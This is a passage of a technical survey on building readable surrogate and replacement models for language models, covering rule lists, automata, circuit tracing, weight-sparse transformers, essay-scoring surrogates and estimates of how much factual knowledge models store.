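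The program chose the best rule for each prediction after seeing the model's answer. If one rule always predicts "play", another always predicts "run", and the model predicts each half of the time, neither rule has a fidelity above 50%, but choosing between them afterwards gives 100% agreement. Nguyen guards against the extreme case, a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, by also reporting the distances. The average distance fell from 0.738 at $M=1$ to 0.274 at $M=7$, and rules that each name a single token could not achieve this. But picking one of 610 templates can still supply a lot of information, up to 9.3 bits, when naming any of the 32,678 tokens in the vocabulary takes 15 bits.

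Back-off, in the last row of the table, has no such help. It finds the longest run of the most recent tokens, up to seven, that occurs anywhere in the training text, and predicts from what followed that run there. It needs only the context, so it is a surrogate in the full sense, and its fidelity is 56.7%. On Wikipedia its fidelity is 43.9%, and looking back more than four tokens does not improve it.

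The templates contain no predictions themselves and all rely on counts from the whole training text. Tables for sequences of up to eight tokens (seven of context and one to predict) can have as many as 3.8 billion rows, or 24 for each of the model's parameters. Looking up one prediction is easy, but the full tables could fill 77 million pages at 50 rows per page.

Nguyen calls the rules a description of the model, not an explanation. A description only requires finding a rule that fits each prediction after the model has made it. An explanation would say why a particular rule applies, so that a reader could tell in advance which rule the model's output will match. The study's best clue comes from five models trained on the same stories in different orders. When their predictions for a context differed little, some rule usually fitted well, even if the context was rare. But low variation indicates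 only that one of the templates fits, not which one.

The results for different model sizes are more encouraging, though limited. In a separate comparison with $M=7$, models of 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters agreed with the closest rule on 63.8%, 64.3% and 65.0% of Wikipedia tokens. The largest model predicted the actual text better than the smallest (54.9% of tokens against 50.0%), so it improved without agreeing less with the rules. Nguyen nevertheless expects that responding to a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics takes more than matching literal tokens, and suggests that rules over categories of words might work better.

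### Rules for attention features

Rules can also describe parts inside the model. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, wrote rules for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model. An attention head combines information from earlier tokens. It gives each token $i$ a share of attention $a_i$, and the shares add up to 1. Friedman and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each head's output to find features, and then asked which tokens activate them. A feature's activation is

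$$\max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_i a_i v_i\Bigr),$$

where $v_i$ measures how strongly the content at token $i$ promotes the feature.

The simplest rules are skip-grams, which match an earlier token and the current one with any number of tokens between them. One feature in the first layer is active when "If" occurs earlier and the current token is "then". Because the gap can have any length, one skip-gram replaces a separate rule for each position.

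Other features are described by absence rules. One is active at the end of web addresses, when "://" comes before "com", unless "twitter" also occurs, because "twitter" draws attention away from "://". The value of $v$ is 0.119 at "://" and −0.007 at "twitter". Suppose "://" normally gets a share of 0.8 and other tokens contribute nothing, so the activation is 0.095. If "twitter" takes half of that share, the activation falls to 0.045. Anyone who named the feature from the texts that activate it most would miss this exception. Friedman and colleagues found absence rules for more than a quarter of features even in the first layer. They also found a few counting rules, including one for a feature that becomes more active as the word "games" is repeated.

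Each rule could test any of about 604 million pairs of input features. The extraction program narrows these to 10,000 by their weights, then ranks the 10,000 by weight or by their estimated effect on the output feature. About 100 skip-gram rules describe most of the features well. Features in higher layers need more rules, and the rules still fit them less well.

The test was fairly easy because it compared the texts that most activate a feature with random texts in which the feature is inactive. Few of the random texts resemble the activating ones, so a rule that is too broad can still score well, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. The score measures whether the rules predict a feature's activity, not the model's next token. Predicting the next token would require rules for the feed-forward layers between the attention layers and for how features combine.

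The size is a problem even without those additions. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and each autoencoder has 2,048 features. At 100 rules per feature, that makes about 29 million rules. Beyond the first layer, the rules test learned features instead of tokens, so a reader has to interpret those features as well.

### Automata

Unlike trees and rule lists, a finite automaton can have loops. It reads a sequence one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. It needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", to compute parity for a sequence of any length.

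Researchers commonly use an algorithm called L\* to extract an automaton from a network. It queries the network on chosen sequences, builds an automaton that fits the outputs and looks for a sequence on which the automaton and the network differ. If it finds one, it revises the automaton and repeats the search.

In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) applied a version of this method to one-layer transformers. They trained three transformers on each of seven simple artificial languages, such as sequences of only ones. For 19 of the 21 transformers, the program recovered exactly the small automaton that defines the language.

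This apparent success is misleading for parity. The transformers had learned parity only for short sequences, and near the end of sequences of 100 symbols they were right 45.8% of the time. The program still returned the correct two-state automaton in two of three runs, because it searched for differences between the automaton and the transformer only on short sequences. In the third run, it reached its time limit with a large automaton. The extracted automata agreed with the transformers about half of the time on the long sequences, so anyone who read the two-state version would have wrongly concluded that the transformer could compute parity at that length.

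In another experiment, Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers to recognize sequences of ones, using only valid examples. On a test that included invalid sequences, the transformers got all of the last ten positions wrong, and the automata extracted from them matched their outputs perfectly. The automata had no state for rejecting a sequence, which showed that the transformers had not learned to reject invalid sequences.

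Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, used larger BERT-type transformers, which classify whole sequences. They trained a recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time, to imitate the transformer, then extracted an automaton from the recurrent network. Their work on binary numbers shows that the results depend greatly on the task.

| Numbers to recognize | Transformer's accuracy | Automaton's agreement with the transformer |
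|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 69.1% |
| Divisible by 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Divisible by 5 | 51.4% | 72.2% |

A binary number is divisible by 4 if it ends in two zeros, but divisibility by 3 depends on every symbol. An automaton needs only three states to track the remainder after division by 3, but the transformer did not learn to do this, and the automaton extracted from it had around 30. Zhang and colleagues take the larger size as a sign that the transformer memorized sequences instead of learning the pattern. They may be right, but the automaton is weak evidence because it disagrees with the transformer on 31% of sequences. Adriaensen and Maene also object that the automaton's states come from the intermediate network and need not correspond to anything in the transformer.

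These languages have only two or a few symbols, but for natural language, researchers have mostly had to restrict what the model can output. In *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) extracted probabilistic automata from GPT-2 while it generated numbers between 0 and 1. When they allowed only the ten digits, statistical tests on 10,000 numbers found no significant difference between the automaton and the model. When they allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, the two still looked alike if the numbers were sorted into ten intervals, but differed clearly with twenty.

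They also limited GPT-2 to ten fields of study and kept the two most likely. After "The man was trained in", these were medicine (57%) and engineering (43%), and after "The woman was trained in", medicine (65%) and business (35%). They then changed a tokenization setting, which split "medicine" into three tokens instead of one. The top choices became art and maths for the man, and art and engineering for the woman. An auditor looking for bias would have reached a different conclusion because of this setting.

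Automata for unrestricted text exist, but they are neither small nor very faithful. A hidden Markov model is an automaton that moves between states at random and emits a token from each. According to *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), a model with $h$ states and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has

$$h^2 + hV + h$$

parameters. With 4,096 states and 50,000 tokens, that is about 222 million. Researchers distil such models from language models to steer the text that these generate, a use for which nobody has to read them. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports that one trained to approximate GPT2-large failed to capture effectively how the continuation depends on the context.

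Automata become small again if each symbol stands for a whole action. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) analyses records of language models using tools for tasks such as fixing software or serving customers. A fixed procedure reduces each message to an activity, such as "search" or "edit". The automaton has one state for each activity, plus a starting state. It has a transition wherever one activity followed another in the records, except that most transitions seen only once are left out. The twelve datasets had 6 to 42 activities each, so the automata had 7 to 43 states.

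Those sizes depend entirely on how finely the procedure divides the activities. The automata also scored close to 100% on "replay fitness", which measures the share of an agent's steps that the automaton permits. This is different from fidelity, because an automaton that permitted every step would score 100%. Cho and colleagues show that their automata are stricter than that, rejecting at least 99.9% of shuffled sequences on the datasets they tested. Still, knowing the previous activity removed only 51% to 68% of the uncertainty about the next.

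The automata are useful for monitoring, and features based on them helped predict which tasks would fail. They reveal less about the models themselves. In one set of customer-service tasks, a single automaton permitted every step that four different language models took. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the sequence of activities more than the model does. Because all four models fit the same automaton, its structure can't explain why they act differently from one another.

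### Scoring essays

Surrogates do much better when the model has a single narrow task. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) built surrogates for transformers that score school essays. They had about 12,700 essays for each of three writing prompts and trained a separate teacher transformer for each prompt and each of two traits, Expression and Conventions (grammar, usage and mechanics), six in all. They described every essay by 61 features, such as average sentence length, vocabulary and overlap between neighbouring sentences, and fitted the surrogates to the transformers' scores.

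Because the outputs are numbers, they measured fidelity by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (T_i - S_i)^2}{\sum_i (T_i - \bar{T})^2}.$$

Here $T_i$ and $S_i$ are the scores that the transformer and the surrogate give to essay $i$, and $\bar{T}$ is the transformer's average score. A surrogate that always outputs $\bar{T}$ gets 0, and a perfect copy gets 1.

| Surrogate | What it adds up or averages | $R^2$ over the six teachers |
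|---|---|---|
| Linear, groups chosen in advance | 6 group averages | 0.33 to 0.57 |
| Linear, groups of correlated features | 3 to 10 group averages | 0.26 to 0.55 |
| Linear, statistical factors | Up to 8 factors | 0.43 to 0.86 |
| Random forest | 100 trees of depth up to 10 | 0.81 to 0.95 |

The forest's advantage is probably larger than it looks, because Hemenway and Wolfe tested the forest on held-out essays but tested the linear surrogates on the essays used to fit them. Even so, the typical error is 44% of the standard deviation of the transformer's scores at an $R^2$ of 0.81, and 22% at 0.95.

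The forest is also too large to read. Its 100 trees of depth 10 can have up to 204,700 nodes, which would fill about 4,100 pages. Hemenway and Wolfe therefore summarized it with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to each output. The resulting ranking of features fits on a page, but nobody can calculate an essay's score from it, so the high $R^2$ applies only to the forest.

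The comparison doesn't show whether a readable surrogate could do nearly as well as the forest. All three linear surrogates compressed the 61 features into at most ten numbers before fitting, which discards information, so Hemenway and Wolfe can't tell whether the forest gained from using the separate features or from combining them in non-linear ways. A single tree, or a linear formula with 61 weights, would help answer this, but they tested neither.

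The narrow scope makes the task easier. The surrogate predicts one number instead of probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens. All the essays answer the same prompt, so the surrogate does not need to identify the topic. Broad qualities such as length and vocabulary also tend to rise and fall with the score. However, each surrogate covers only one trait on one prompt, and fidelity measured on that prompt does not carry over to others.

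The results also depend heavily on the chosen features, whose names can mislead. "Cohesion strength", the most important feature for all six teachers, combines the overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences, so it partly measures length. "Average word frequency" is calculated from average word length, not word frequencies. The feature for grammatical errors checks only certain cases of subject-verb agreement.

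This matters most for Conventions, where only 12% to 18% of the importance of the top 15 features belonged to features that Hemenway and Wolfe had matched to the scoring guide for that trait, compared with 90% to 95% for Expression. The transformers may be scoring length and cohesion when they should be scoring grammar. Alternatively, they may detect grammatical errors that the crude features miss, and the forest may use length as a substitute because better writers also write more. The matching, which one researcher did by judgment, may also be incomplete. The surrogate's high fidelity does not help decide between these explanations.

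### Other judgments by language models

Several recent methods copy the judgments of general-purpose language models, such as whether a film review is positive. *Learning to Explain* (2025) builds a surrogate from prototypes, or typical examples, and measures how often the surrogate gives the same label as the language model. It also tests whether removing the most important sentence changes the model's decision, which is a more direct check on the explanation than matching labels.

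*LAMP* (2025) takes its features from the language model's own explanations of its answers and fits a linear formula to the model's decisions around a particular input. The formula is short, but it applies only near that input. A good fit would show that the decisions vary consistently with the model's stated reasons, but not that those reasons produced the decisions.

Language models can also help to find features for other surrogates. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), language models compare pairs of texts and give reasons for their preferences, and a statistical model combines the reasons into a list of features. The list therefore depends less on what a researcher expects to matter. The method recovered features significantly better than asking a language model for them directly, and these features captured most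 of the information needed for prediction with less redundancy. The paper also extends the approach to auditing a language model's own decisions. But a person or a language model still has to judge whether a new text has a feature such as "the letter sounds enthusiastic". If a language model does this, the surrogate contains another model that nobody can read.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, whose internals outsiders can't inspect. It found that two models can agree in their predictions without giving similar importance to the same parts of the input. Changing the input gives better evidence of whether two models rely on the same things. With the essay scorers, for example, researchers could add correct but repetitive sentences to an essay and see whether the transformer's Conventions score rises as the forest predicts. They could then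 introduce grammatical errors that none of the 61 features measures. If the transformer's score fell while the forest's stayed the same, the transformer would be using something the forest leaves out.

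## Readable replacements for parts of language models

Researchers can swap some of a language model's internal parts for more readable ones trained to imitate them, instead of copying only the model's outputs. The result, called a replacement model, still predicts the next token, so fidelity means the same as before, but a reader can also follow some of the steps between the text and the prediction.

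A decision tree can't store an intermediate result, so it repeats the same tests on many branches. Replacing a model's parts separately can avoid this repetition, which makes a single tree larger. Suppose an output depends on ten yes-or-no features, and computing each feature takes a tree with five leaves. A single tree that computes them in turn has $5^{10}$ leaves, or about 9.8 million. A model that computes each feature once and passes on the results needs ten trees with 50 leaves in total, plus a final rule for at most 1,024 combinations.

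Attention saves space in a similar way. To continue "Lily gave Ben her hat. Ben thanked", a rule list needed a separate rule for every name in every position. One attention head can handle all these cases by finding the giver and copying the name.

### Circuit tracing

Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a small 18-layer transformer and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Transformers alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process the information at each token. Both kinds of layer read from a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and add their results to it. Circuit tracing replaces only the feed-forward layers.

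The replacement part is a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, but a transcoder receives a layer's input and predicts the layer's output, so it can take the layer's place. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer's output and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features and the predicted output of the layer are

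$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell} a^k.$$

JumpReLU sets every number below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the true output $y^\ell$, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku. A list with one line per feature would fill 200,000 pages for the 18-layer model and 600,000 for Haiku. But on average, only 88 features are active per token for the 18-layer model and 235 for Haiku.

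The 18-layer model's most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases with the 10-million-feature transcoder in place. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes its easy predictions and its mistakes, so the figure isn't comparable with the fidelity of Nguyen's back-off rule, which covers ordinary text. The predictions differ partly because errors build up, as they do in copied agents. The transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations changed by its own earlier errors.

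Ameisen and colleagues correct these errors when they study a particular prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the factors that rescale its activations, and hold both fixed. They then add the error, $y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$, back at each layer. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt.

This exact match is no evidence that the transcoder is good, because one that always output zero would match just as well. The error terms would then contain everything the feed-forward layers did. The transcoder's quality depends on how much of the output comes from features rather than from unexplained error terms. The average reconstruction error, on a normalized scale, was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

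### From millions of connections to a graph

With attention fixed, a feature's direct effect on another is its activation times a weight. If two features with activations 2 and 3 have weights of 0.5 and −0.2 to a third, they contribute 1 and −0.6, for a total of 0.4. Ameisen and colleagues draw these effects as a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs.

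Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so a program removes the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output. The table shows the results for one prompt, in which the 18-layer model completes an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that remain in the graph, rather than from error terms and deleted nodes.

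| Pruning setting | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first nodes reduces completeness only slightly, but later cuts reduce it more per node, much as in the pruning of trees. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers then group similar features by hand to get a diagram that fits on a page.

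One such diagram shows how Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features compute that a 6 and a 9 give a sum ending in 5, while others estimate that the sum is around 92. Together they produce 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model output 98, as if it had added 9 to itself but kept the right tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model output 91. The diagram correctly separates the two calculations but doesn't fully predict what happens when one of them fails.

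Knowledge Atlas, an online collection of research notes, reports that the method gives satisfying insight for about 25% of prompts. This figure is based on the judgment of the people reading the graphs and does not measure fidelity.

Fixed attention explains some of the failures. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the information came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. In other cases, the error terms hide the computation. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace why the model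 refused.

Adding features to a transcoder improves its match with the original outputs but can make individual features too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all twelve. They found none, and the features of larger transcoders were less general. A decision tree grows in a similar way when it needs a separate branch for each context.

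A list of all connections between features, valid for every prompt, would be closer to a surrogate of the whole model. Ameisen and colleagues found most of these connections hard to interpret. Features that are never active together can still have large weights between them, because millions of features share the same residual stream. The team got its clearest results when it considered only the 2,931 features of the 18-layer model that were active in two-digit addition.

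### The right output by a different route

A transcoder learns to match the original model's outputs, but it may calculate them differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing features in the original model. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences between features in the graph. They also changed activations in both the original and the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects had similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

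*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) identifies one cause of unfaithfulness. In a toy model whose workings were known, cross-layer transcoders could replace a calculation of several steps with a sum of single steps. The penalty for active features can favour this shortcut.

The reason is visible in the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used, which for feature $i$ is proportional to

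$$\tanh(c\,\lVert W_i \rVert\, a_i),$$

where $a_i$ is its activation, $W_i$ joins all its output weights into one vector and $c$ is a constant. Suppose the original model recognizes "Copenhagen" in one layer and uses that result to produce "Denmark" in a later layer. Two features, each with an activation of 1 and an output vector of length 1, would cost $2\tanh(c)$. A single Copenhagen feature could write both results itself. Its joined vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so it costs $\tanh(\sqrt{2}\,c)$, which is always less. The outputs are identical, but the replacement no longer contains the step from Copenhagen to Denmark. Anyone who wanted to know what would happen if that step failed would get the wrong answer.

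The mismatch can also affect the features themselves. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on TinyStories, a dataset of children's stories. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at each token. The neurons are therefore the true units of the calculation, and most are easy to describe. Given a description of a neuron, a language model correctly predicted whether it would be active in 86.6% of cases, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary transformer with the same prediction loss and 50% for guessing.

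Korznikov and colleagues then trained a transcoder on one layer, giving it the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. It reproduced the layer's output with a normalized error of only 1%, but its features still differed noticeably from the layer's neurons. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest feature was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder did worse, at 0.465.

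One way to avoid this is to trace the model's own neurons, which need no reconstruction. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also at ICML 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse-autoencoder features, and they trace circuits through these neurons. But many neurons respond to unrelated things and are hard to name. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, neurons did clearly worse than transcoder features, including on measures of interpretability.

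### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the connections sparse instead. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was not zero. Each neuron in these models has few connections, so a reader has less to trace.

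To measure the benefit of sparsity, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They deleted nodes by fixing them at their average activation, and stopped at a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. They measured a circuit's size by the number of connections left. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary (dense) model with the same loss on general code.

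In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the current position. The circuit works wherever the string begins.

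Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding tokens and treats a high average as a nested list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would misclassify long nested lists as flat. The full model and dense models of similar ability did make this mistake. Predicting an error on new inputs is much stronger evidence of fidelity than reproducing correct answers on the original task.

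These examples are among the easiest. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and spent about a day studying each by hand. The main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, few enough to trace without knowing the task. The main parts of the bracket circuit have about 1,500, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it the same way.

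Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger with the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still gives the same limit and describes the extra computation as substantial.

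Work in 2026 has instead studied the small models in more detail. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

A sparse model is a new network, so its circuits don't automatically explain an existing one. Gao and colleagues tried to connect a dense model to a sparse model trained alongside it, using "bridges" that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The experiments tested two hand-picked signals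 in a four-layer model, so they show that a bridge can translate some signals but not that the sparse model explains the dense one as a whole.

### A language model with named concepts

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) is a much larger model built to be readable, with 8 billion parameters. Just before the output, it divides its internal representation into about 33,000 concepts that people named in advance, about 100,000 learned during training, and a remainder. Each concept adds a separate amount to the score of each possible token, so a user can see which concepts contributed to a token and turn them up or down.

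Guide Labs reports that Steerling has a higher average score on seven benchmarks than LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-7B, two models from 2023, and took less computation to train. Readable concepts therefore don't rule out useful performance at this size. On held-out text, concepts made up more than 84% of the contribution to each token, and removing the rest had little effect on several benchmarks.

The 84% combines named and discovered concepts. If named concepts supplied 10% and discovered ones 74%, someone would still have to interpret most of the features in the explanation. The names may also be unreliable. Guide Labs reports a 96.2% chance that its detector ranks a passage containing a named concept above one without it. That score does not rule out leakage, as in other concept models. *Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the release, objects that training features to match labels could make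 the model look interpretable even if the named concepts had no causal effect.

Editing a concept changes the output because the concepts feed directly into the token scores. But the rest of the 8-billion-parameter network calculates the concept activations, and only the last step is readable, as with the tree on VGG16's features.

### Familiar inputs and new ones

A simplified model can match the original on the inputs used to build it but follow a different rule on other inputs. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reports this in circuits from two-layer sparse transformers trained on simple stories. Drori confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than dense ones, then tested whether the circuits work the same way as the full models.

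One task was to choose the last word of sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the examples used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders. Two rules therefore give the right answer:

- Use the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Use the pronoun that does not match the second name.

A rule that chooses the pronoun from the second name alone fails when both names have the same gender. In "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the answer should be "him", but the rule gives "her". The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it could not have been relying on that rule. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched, so a reader of one of these circuits would have found a short,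 clear rule that the model does not follow.

Pruning can produce abilities that the model never had. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after a sentence about a boy. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, while the ordinary pronoun task took about ten nodes. Deleting nodes changes what the remaining ones do, so a program that searches for the best set of deletions can create a mechanism that the full model doesn't have. In one pronoun circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over all the words, although it attended to the name in the full model.

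Gao and colleagues deleted nodes by setting them to their averages. Drori set them to zero instead, because this gave smaller circuits. Drori now thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for the pronoun task would have had around 100 nodes. A commenter on Drori's post proposes a stricter test, in which an opponent tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which discarded nodes to switch off. A circuit that works only because certain deletions cancel out would not pass.

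### A four-part test

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, set out explicit conditions for a faithful surrogate. Their teachers are transformers that receive a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of further rows without any additional training. A simple rule counts as faithful if it meets four conditions:

1. Its predicted probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
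2. Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's.
3. Its labels agree with the model's, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8.
4. It still works after an intervention that preserves only the parts of the model named in the rule.

Cohen's kappa corrects fidelity for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0},$$

where $F$ is fidelity and $F_0$ is the agreement expected if the two gave their labels independently but equally often. A single leaf that reaches 95% fidelity by always outputting "no" has a kappa of zero.

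For the model TabPFNv2, the rule is a vote in which labelled rows are weighted by the attention a new row gives them at the ninth layer. For TabICLv2, the rule averages the final internal representations of each class and gives a new row the label of the nearest average. The TabPFNv2 rule met all four conditions on 40 of 49 datasets, and the TabICLv2 rule met them on 43. A third model, Mitra, also seems to use a vote, but the rule's accuracy was 4.5 points too low.

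Accuracy alone could not have identified these rules. On TabICLv2, three different rules are almost equally accurate. The nearest class average reaches 85.4%, a vote among the five nearest rows 85.6% and a linear formula 85.9%, compared with 86.4% for the model itself. Even if the three rules agreed on every row, that wouldn't show which of them, if any, describes the model's calculation.

When Biloš and colleagues made TabPFNv2 spread its attention evenly at the ninth layer, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about the same as always guessing the most common class. The model therefore needs its usual attention pattern at that layer. They note that this shows only that the pattern is necessary, and that later layers may also contribute when there are many classes. The replacement rule is short partly because it takes the attention weights as given. Explaining how the model computes them would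 require explaining the earlier layers.

The fourth condition also depends on which inputs the researchers use. Drori's misleading pronoun circuits solved the pruning examples with every other node switched off, so they would pass an intervention test on those examples. Only sentences with two names of the same gender revealed the wrong rule. Biloš and colleagues looked for similar cases by altering their tables in ways that should cause errors if each rule is correct. For example, if TabPFNv2 takes a vote, changing the labels of the few rows that receive the most attention should cause disproportionately many errors. The alterations caused the predicted failures.

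## Whether a whole frontier model could have a readable surrogate

The surrogates and replacement models described so far cover small networks, single tasks or parts of larger models. Whether anyone could write a readable surrogate of a whole frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, depends on what the surrogate has to match:

- the model's output on every possible input,
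- its output on most of the prompts that people ordinarily enter, or
- its output on one task, or on inputs that involve one hazard, such as requests for malware.

The main obstacle to a broad match is that a frontier model stores a great many separate facts, which would take up space in a surrogate written in any language.

### How many pages the facts would fill

No rule can predict a sports club's founding year from its name. If a model correctly gives the founding years of a million clubs, a surrogate that gives the same answers must contain those years in some form, because anyone could recover the full list by querying it. The surrogate therefore can't be shorter than the shortest encoding of the list. This argument depends only on what the model does, whereas the bounds for smooth functions were for the worst possible function.

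Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information language models can store. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained models on short biographies about them. They then calculated how many bits a model must store to answer as accurately as it did. A birth date with 67,200 possible values takes about 16 bits, and the five attributes average 9.3 bits. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size, and those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter.

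Other measurements give different figures. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found that GPT-type models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter when memorizing random data. A similar experiment with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter.

The largest model of known size that Bojie Li (2026) tested in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* has 1.6 trillion parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store 3.2 trillion bits. If each fact takes ten bits and one printed line, those bits would fill 320 billion lines, or 6.4 billion pages at 50 lines per page.

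| Bits per parameter | Basis | Facts | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | Random data (Morris and colleagues) | 576 billion | 11.5 billion |
| 2 | Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 320 billion | 6.4 billion |
| 0.8 | Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 128 billion | 2.6 billion |
| 0.05 | Biographies mixed with junk text, each fact seen 100 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 8 billion | 160 million |

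The bits per parameter were measured on artificial data in much smaller models. The page counts assume that a frontier model fills its capacity with facts, and the true number of pages could be far lower. In the last row, seven-eighths of the training text was junk, and the models kept a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without it. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. Those would fill up to 28 million pages, which would take 53 years to read at a page a minute without a break.

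Closed models may know more than the largest open ones. Bojie Li estimated the effective size of closed models from how many obscure questions they could answer, after calibrating the test on 93 open models. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a likely range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The test underestimates the size of models that often refuse to answer.

Better training doesn't seem to shorten the list. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores on these questions at a given model size rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores at a given size on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult scientific reasoning, rose by about two points a month.

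### Agreement on every input

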